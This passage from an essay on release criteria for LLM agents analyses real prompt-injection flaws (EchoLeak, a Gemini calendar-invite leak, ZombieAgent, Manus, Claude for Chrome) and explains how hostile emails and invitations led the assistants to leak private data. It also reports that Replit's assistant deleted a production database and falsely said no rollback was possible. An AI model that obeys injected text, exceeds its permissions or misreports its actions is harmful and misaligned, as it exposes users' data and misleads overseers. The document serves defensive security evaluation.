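The second row matters because a payment may look fine until the clerk sees an identical one from that morning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies this idea more broadly with a screen that links the agent's earlier actions to the one awaiting approval and shows their combined effect.

The approval should cover one exact call to one version of the tool and expire if unused. If an email gives a new bank account, the clerk should phone the supplier on the number in the register before approving, because no screen can show whether the email is fraudulent. Approval is generally a weak safeguard against leaks, since a clerk can't recognise private data that a hijacked model has encoded in a payment reference.

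No study has established how rare approvals must be. Rarity alone isn't enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A company could start by using rules to decide every ordinary invoice and sending each clerk no more than about five exceptions a day. It should then measure whether the clerks catch bad requests.

The company can measure how often clerks miss bad requests by planting some, such as a changed account number or a second payment for the same delivery, with the payments going to the dummy bank. If clerks refuse 59 in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of requests like those. Four clerks who each receive one planted request a day would finish the test in 15 working days. The result may be slightly optimistic, because clerks who see a bad request every day have more reason to stay alert than clerks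 who see one a year. The company should therefore keep planting occasional requests after release and withdraw the assistant's power to pay if clerks start to miss them.

By this standard, a version of the assistant that asks a clerk to approve all 40 of the day's payments should stay blocked, however good the screen is. The company could clear the block by adding the register and order rules, so that the clerk sees only the few payments that don't fit them.

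## Would such criteria have prevented real failures?

A register check can stop a hostile invoice in a test, but that doesn't show whether blocking releases prevents harm in practice. Supporters of staged release can argue that vendors have fixed many flaws before any criminal used them. Five flaws that researchers found in released products between 2025 and July 2026 help test that argument.

### Three assistants that leaked private data

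EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The attack began with an email from an outsider to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material, and the email's text led the model to put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) wrote that, as far as his team knew, neither a setting nor care by the user could have prevented this.

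Copilot already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved addresses. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past all three. The classifier missed the email because it read like a request to a colleague, the filter missed one way of writing a link, and the browser rule allowed the address of a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites.

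Two of the design conditions would have blocked Copilot. It combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out without approval, and its chat window displayed model output that could make the browser contact another server. But a reviewer who only checked that a list of approved addresses existed would have passed it, just as a reviewer might have passed Cursor for having a list of approved commands.

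Microsoft could have known about the danger without foreseeing the exact route of attack. It put Copilot on general sale in November 2023, after Greshake and colleagues had named email assistants as a likely target. Willison (2025) wrote that the same pattern had already appeared in "a dozen different products".

Microsoft also had a more specific warning. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a security researcher's account, describes an earlier leak from the same product that started with a hostile email and needed the user to click a link. When the researcher reported one part of it in January 2024, Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. He objected that the fault would matter more as part of a longer attack, and in February he demonstrated such an attack by taking sales data. Teams can underrate a fault like this when they rate each fault separately, and a criterion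 that covers the whole path from email to leak makes that less likely.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other ways Copilot could still leak data, including one that used an HTML preview. Microsoft has since patched these leaks as CVE-2026-24299.

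Google's Gemini had a similar flaw in its calendar features. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports on research by the security firm Miggo, in which an outsider sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it summarised their private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event, and gave them a harmless reply. The Hacker News explains that under many companies' calendar settings, the outsider could read the new event.

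Here the data leaked through an ordinary calendar event. An event's visibility setting is a privileged parameter, but a team may overlook it because it has a default. A small fix would be to have the program make an event private whenever Gemini creates it after reading an outsider's invitation.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, so Google knew that invitations could carry them. Some attacks deleted calendar events, and one opened the windows in a researcher's flat. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk.

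Google responded with better detection, stricter handling of web addresses and more requests for confirmation. Google (2025) gave deleting a calendar event as an example of a risky action that might require the user's consent, but creating an event in Miggo's attack required none. Creating an event looks less dangerous than deleting one, but it can expose private data to anyone who can read the event. Google has since added protections against Miggo's attack as well, according to Android Authority.

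The third leak involved ChatGPT's connectors, which let it read a user's email, cloud files and other accounts. The security firm Radware called the flaw ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes how hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT send private data to an outsider before the user saw the content. Radware also showed that hostile text could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory or spread to other people through the inbox. Radware's *ZombieAgent* says the memory feature is on by default.

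ChatGPT therefore met the same condition of combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It also saved notes influenced by a stranger's text. OpenAI had already seen a similar attack path. Radware reported a leak through Gmail in June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware reported ZombieAgent that September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

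TechRadar reports that connectors moved from beta to general release in December 2025 and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December but didn't explain how. OpenAI therefore had the report for months while the feature was still in beta. It isn't clear whether the fix came before the general release, but if it did, this may be an example of an unannounced release gate that worked.

### Two flaws that fit the criteria less well

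Manus is a general-purpose agent that can run code and connect to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email containing disguised code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus decoded the text, ran it on a server and warned the user only afterwards. Manus had caught a plainer hidden instruction in an earlier attempt, so it could have scored well on a test with obvious attacks.

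The condition on running unchecked model output applies here, but Manus is supposed to run code, so whether the flaw should block a release depends on what that code can reach from its sandbox. Salt Labs ran only a basic, harmless statement, so its test showed that the code ran but not how much damage an attacker could have done.

An earlier attack had suggested that the sandbox was too open. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an injection that made Manus expose part of its machine to the internet without asking anyone or restricting who could connect. The tool Manus used was privileged, and its missing policy check was a clear reason to block release. Salt Labs says its own attack no longer works.

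Of the four agent attacks that Constantin describes from about ten days in July 2026, the Claude for Chrome flaw is the hardest to fit to such criteria. Claude's extension accepted clicks that other extensions had forged, so an attacker didn't need to manipulate the model with hostile text.

The criterion closest to covering this flaw requires the company to trust every source that influences the choice of tool. A reviewer listing those sources in the table would probably have written "the user's click" and stopped there. Finding the flaw required asking how the extension verified that a click was real. Claude for Chrome would have failed the condition on combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, but fixing that could have left clicks just as easy to forge. Criteria for injection therefore have to supplement an ordinary security review, which should check how each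 part of a program verifies the identity of whoever or whatever it interacts with.

### What each set of criteria would have caught

Help Net Security's article on OWASP's 2026 report describes two other incidents, both of which affected real users. In March 2026, an automated attack put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a component that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

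The table applies the three positions to all seven cases.

| Case | Path to the effect | Design conditions | Attack tests | Blockers for a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email to a leak through an image address | Would block | Might miss it if the hostile emails were obvious | Would block, because nobody can undo a leak |
| Gemini calendar | Invitation to a leak through a new event | Would block | Should find it if testers combine invitations with event creation | Would block, for the same reason |
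| ZombieAgent | Email to a leak from OpenAI's servers | Would block | Should find it if testers vary the attacks from ShadowLeak | Would block, for the same reason |
| Manus | Email to code running on a server | Would block if the code could reach anything valuable | Might miss it, because Manus caught plainer attacks | Depends on what the code could reach |
| Claude for Chrome | Forged click to reading private accounts | Would miss this flaw | Would miss it | Would miss this flaw |
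| LiteLLM | Poisoned update to a backdoor | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would miss it |
| Replit | Ordinary use to a deleted database | Would block, because the assistant had broad credentials | Would miss it, because nobody attacked | Might pass, because a rollback was possible |

No injection criterion would have caught the LiteLLM attack, because the component changed after developers had released the applications that used it. A rule to install only versions the team has tested would have reduced the exposure. The Replit case shows why a team should demonstrate its recovery procedure before release. The assistant wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, so a user who believed it might not have tried one.

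These verdicts benefit from hindsight, since the right condition is easy to name once a researcher has shown how an email can lead to a leak. But in four of the five researchers' cases, someone had already reported a related flaw in the same product. For those products, the most useful gate might have been a check after the first report, when the vendor fixed one route and had a chance to look for others. Microsoft's own process required such a search when a review revealed a pattern of flaws.

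### Who was harmed

The five product flaws led to no publicly known theft. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Published accounts of the other four describe tests by researchers. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean that it worked on a real product, not that attackers used it.

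An outsider could have exploited one of these flaws unnoticed. Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak's victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image. Microsoft can search its own server records, so its statement carries some weight. For a product with poor logs, a lack of known victims would be much weaker evidence.

Blocking these releases would therefore have prevented a large exposure, but no documented theft. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and EchoLeak, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, stayed unpatched for about four months after Microsoft learned of it. ZombieAgent stayed unpatched for about three months. By comparison, Chromium aims to patch critical flaws on users' machines in under 30 days.

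Supporters of staged release could fairly count EchoLeak as a success for finding and repairing flaws, since the vendor fixed the product before the details became public. But this depended on an honest researcher finding the flaw before an attacker did. A company can encourage that with a bug bounty, but it can't control who finds a flaw first.

LiteLLM had nearly 47,000 downloads during the three hours when the poisoned versions were available. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not a count of victims. It was still an attack on real users, and because it came through the supply chain, injection tests would not have reduced a company's exposure to it.

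### Why published flaws are a biased sample

OWASP's 2026 report also counted security advisories (public notices of flaws) in the code repositories of agent projects. It tracked 53 projects, of which 28 were coding agents. Help Net Security gives the five highest counts:

| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
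| Roo-Code | 11 |

These advisory counts don't show which projects are least secure. A project that looks hard for flaws and publishes every one will have a higher count than a careless project that publishes none. Popular projects attract more researchers, and older ones have had longer to accumulate advisories. The counts also cover all kinds of security flaws, so they don't show how many began with injected text.

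The published product flaws are a similarly biased sample. Researchers choose famous products because a leak from Copilot brings more attention than a leak from a company's in-house accounts assistant. Several of them work for firms that sell security products, which gives them a reason to publish alarming results. Criminals don't publish the flaws they find. Companies usually don't disclose the flaws they catch before release, so the failures of release gates are easier to see than their successes.

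The most serious problem is that all of these products turned out to have a flaw, so they can show that a criterion recognises bad designs but not how many good products it would delay. Suppose 200 assistants read email and can send data out, and researchers find leaks in ten of them. A criterion that blocks all 200 would catch every known leak, but it would also stop 190 products with no known leak. Some of those 190 probably have leaks that nobody has looked for, and others may be safe.

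A fairer test would give reviewers the design documents for older products, some later found to have flaws and some that skilled attackers had failed to break. The reviewers would apply the criteria without knowing which were which. If they blocked nearly every product, the criteria would be too broad to guide a release decision.

### Releases that companies have held back

Microsoft delayed its Recall feature over security in 2024. Recall, an AI feature planned for new PCs that June, took regular snapshots of the screen so that users could search their past activity. Researchers who examined early versions found that other programs on the same PC could read the stored text. Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off by default, encrypt its data and require users to prove their presence. Microsoft then withdrew Recall from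 the launch and released it generally in April 2025.

Delaying Recall produced a safer design, but the case is poor evidence that internal gates work, because Microsoft had announced the feature with the fault in place and outsiders found it within weeks. The fault also wasn't prompt injection, and a reviewer could have found it by asking which programs could open the file.

No company appears to have publicly documented delaying an agent product because of prompt injection. The nearest case is a restricted release, in which Anthropic limited its browser agent to 1,000 users while it tried to reduce the attack success rate.

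The clearest example of a test before launch is Perplexity's hiring of the security firm Trail of Bits before it released its Comet browser. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the auditors first worked out what an attacker could reach, then demonstrated four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Perplexity has published an account of how it addressed the findings. The audit shows that testers can find such a path before the public does, which is the least a release gate requires, but it doesn't show that Perplexity held the launch until it had closed the path.

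### Microsoft's results before and after its security process

Since companies rarely publish their delays, the best available outcome data comes from older software. Lipner and Howard compared Microsoft products from before and after the company introduced its Security Development Lifecycle. Windows Server 2003 was the first version of Windows developed with most of the process. Microsoft issued fewer critical and important security bulletins for it in the first year after release than for Windows 2000 in its first year.

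They made two similar comparisons within single products, and the number of bulletins fell in both. For the database program SQL Server 2000, they compared the 24 months before and after an update that followed a security push. For the mail server Exchange 2000, they used 18 months on each side. Microsoft also issued only one bulletin in two years for the web server in Windows Server 2003, and the flaw was in a component that wasn't installed by default.

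Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but thought it premature to claim conclusively that the process worked. Their caution was justified because Microsoft introduced training, threat modelling, code review, testing tools and a final review at around the same time. The figures therefore don't show how much the final review, which served as the release gate, contributed. A company that copied only that review might benefit much less.

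In the comparisons within one product, later counts could fall without any new process, because researchers may find the easiest flaws in the product's first years. The Windows comparison partly avoids this by using the first year after each release. However, Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft had a formal severity scale, so Microsoft had to rate those older bulletins afterwards. Bulletin counts also measure flaws that people found and Microsoft announced, not harm to customers.

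Lipner and Howard report that the gate itself, the Final Security Review, had a significant effect on which features Windows Server 2003 shipped with switched on. If someone later finds a flaw in a feature, fewer people are exposed if it is off by default, as the web server example illustrates. Nobody can say how many attacks these changes prevented.

### The case against outside approval

The strongest evidence against release gates comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme, now part of Google, that studies how organisations build and release software. In one DORA survey reported in *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), respondents described how their organisations approved changes to live software. Some needed approval from a manager or committee outside the team for every change, and others only for high-risk changes. The rest relied on review by colleagues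 or had no approval process.

Teams that needed outside approval for every change released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure, but their share of failed changes was no lower. The researchers concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process. They reasoned that an outsider who knows little about a complex program is unlikely to spot a fault in a change by reading about it. Waiting for approval can also lead teams to release changes in batches, which makes each release harder to check.

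A survey of this kind can show correlation but not causation. Companies that have had many failures may respond by adding an approval committee. Suppose 20% of a bank's changes used to fail, and a new committee cut that to 15%. If 15% of changes also fail at a younger company with no committee, the survey would show no difference between the two, even though the committee helped.

DORA's measure of failure also excludes most of the failures a security gate is meant to prevent. A change counts as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. Copilot kept answering questions normally while EchoLeak was open, so the release that introduced the flaw would have counted as a success.

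The two sets of evidence therefore conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's figures cover security flaws after a company changed its whole way of working, while DORA's cover service failures under different approval rules. A company could reasonably conclude from both that security work throughout development is valuable and that a committee meeting at the end is a poor substitute.

### What automatic criteria can speed up

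Software can check many stop-ship criteria without a committee. For example, it can test every new version by calling the accounts assistant's payment function with an unregistered account. If the payment goes through, the release stops, and the developers learn why while they still remember the change. DORA's researchers recommended this approach, with peer review and automated tests that detect and reject bad changes.

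Automation may be the only practical choice for some products. According to Help Net Security, OWASP tracked seven projects that release updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. At that pace, more than 80 other releases would come out during a four-week pre-release review.

An automatic criterion avoids the delay that DORA measured, but if it is set up badly, it can give the wrong result every time. If Google had tested only whether Gemini asked before deleting an event, each new version would have passed even though event creation was still open to attack. Someone still has to decide which tools are privileged, which channels carry text from strangers, and who can read what the application writes.

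People can concentrate on those decisions when the answers might change. The program that builds the accounts assistant can compare the assistant's tools, permissions and sources of text with the list a reviewer last approved. If nothing has changed, the release ships if it passes the automatic tests. If a developer has added a tool that edits supplier records, the release waits until a person has reviewed it. A company that makes 50 releases in a quarter, three of which add a tool or permission, would need three reviews instead of 50.

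DORA's results tentatively support this arrangement. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear link with delivery performance, so it may delay releases less than requiring approval for every change. That result doesn't show that the reviews prevent attacks. Exceptions would still need a senior manager's signature. If a team requests an exception every week, the delay that automation removed will return, and the company should fix the rule or the product.

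No one seems to have isolated the effect of release criteria for LLM applications from that of the other precautions a careful company takes. A group of companies could do so by randomly choosing which applications must pass the criteria, then having the same outside testers attack all of them after release. If 20% of the applications exempt from the criteria and 10% of those subject to them had a severe flaw, the study would need about 200 applications in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It should also record how long each release was delayed and how many legitimate features companies removed to meet the criteria.
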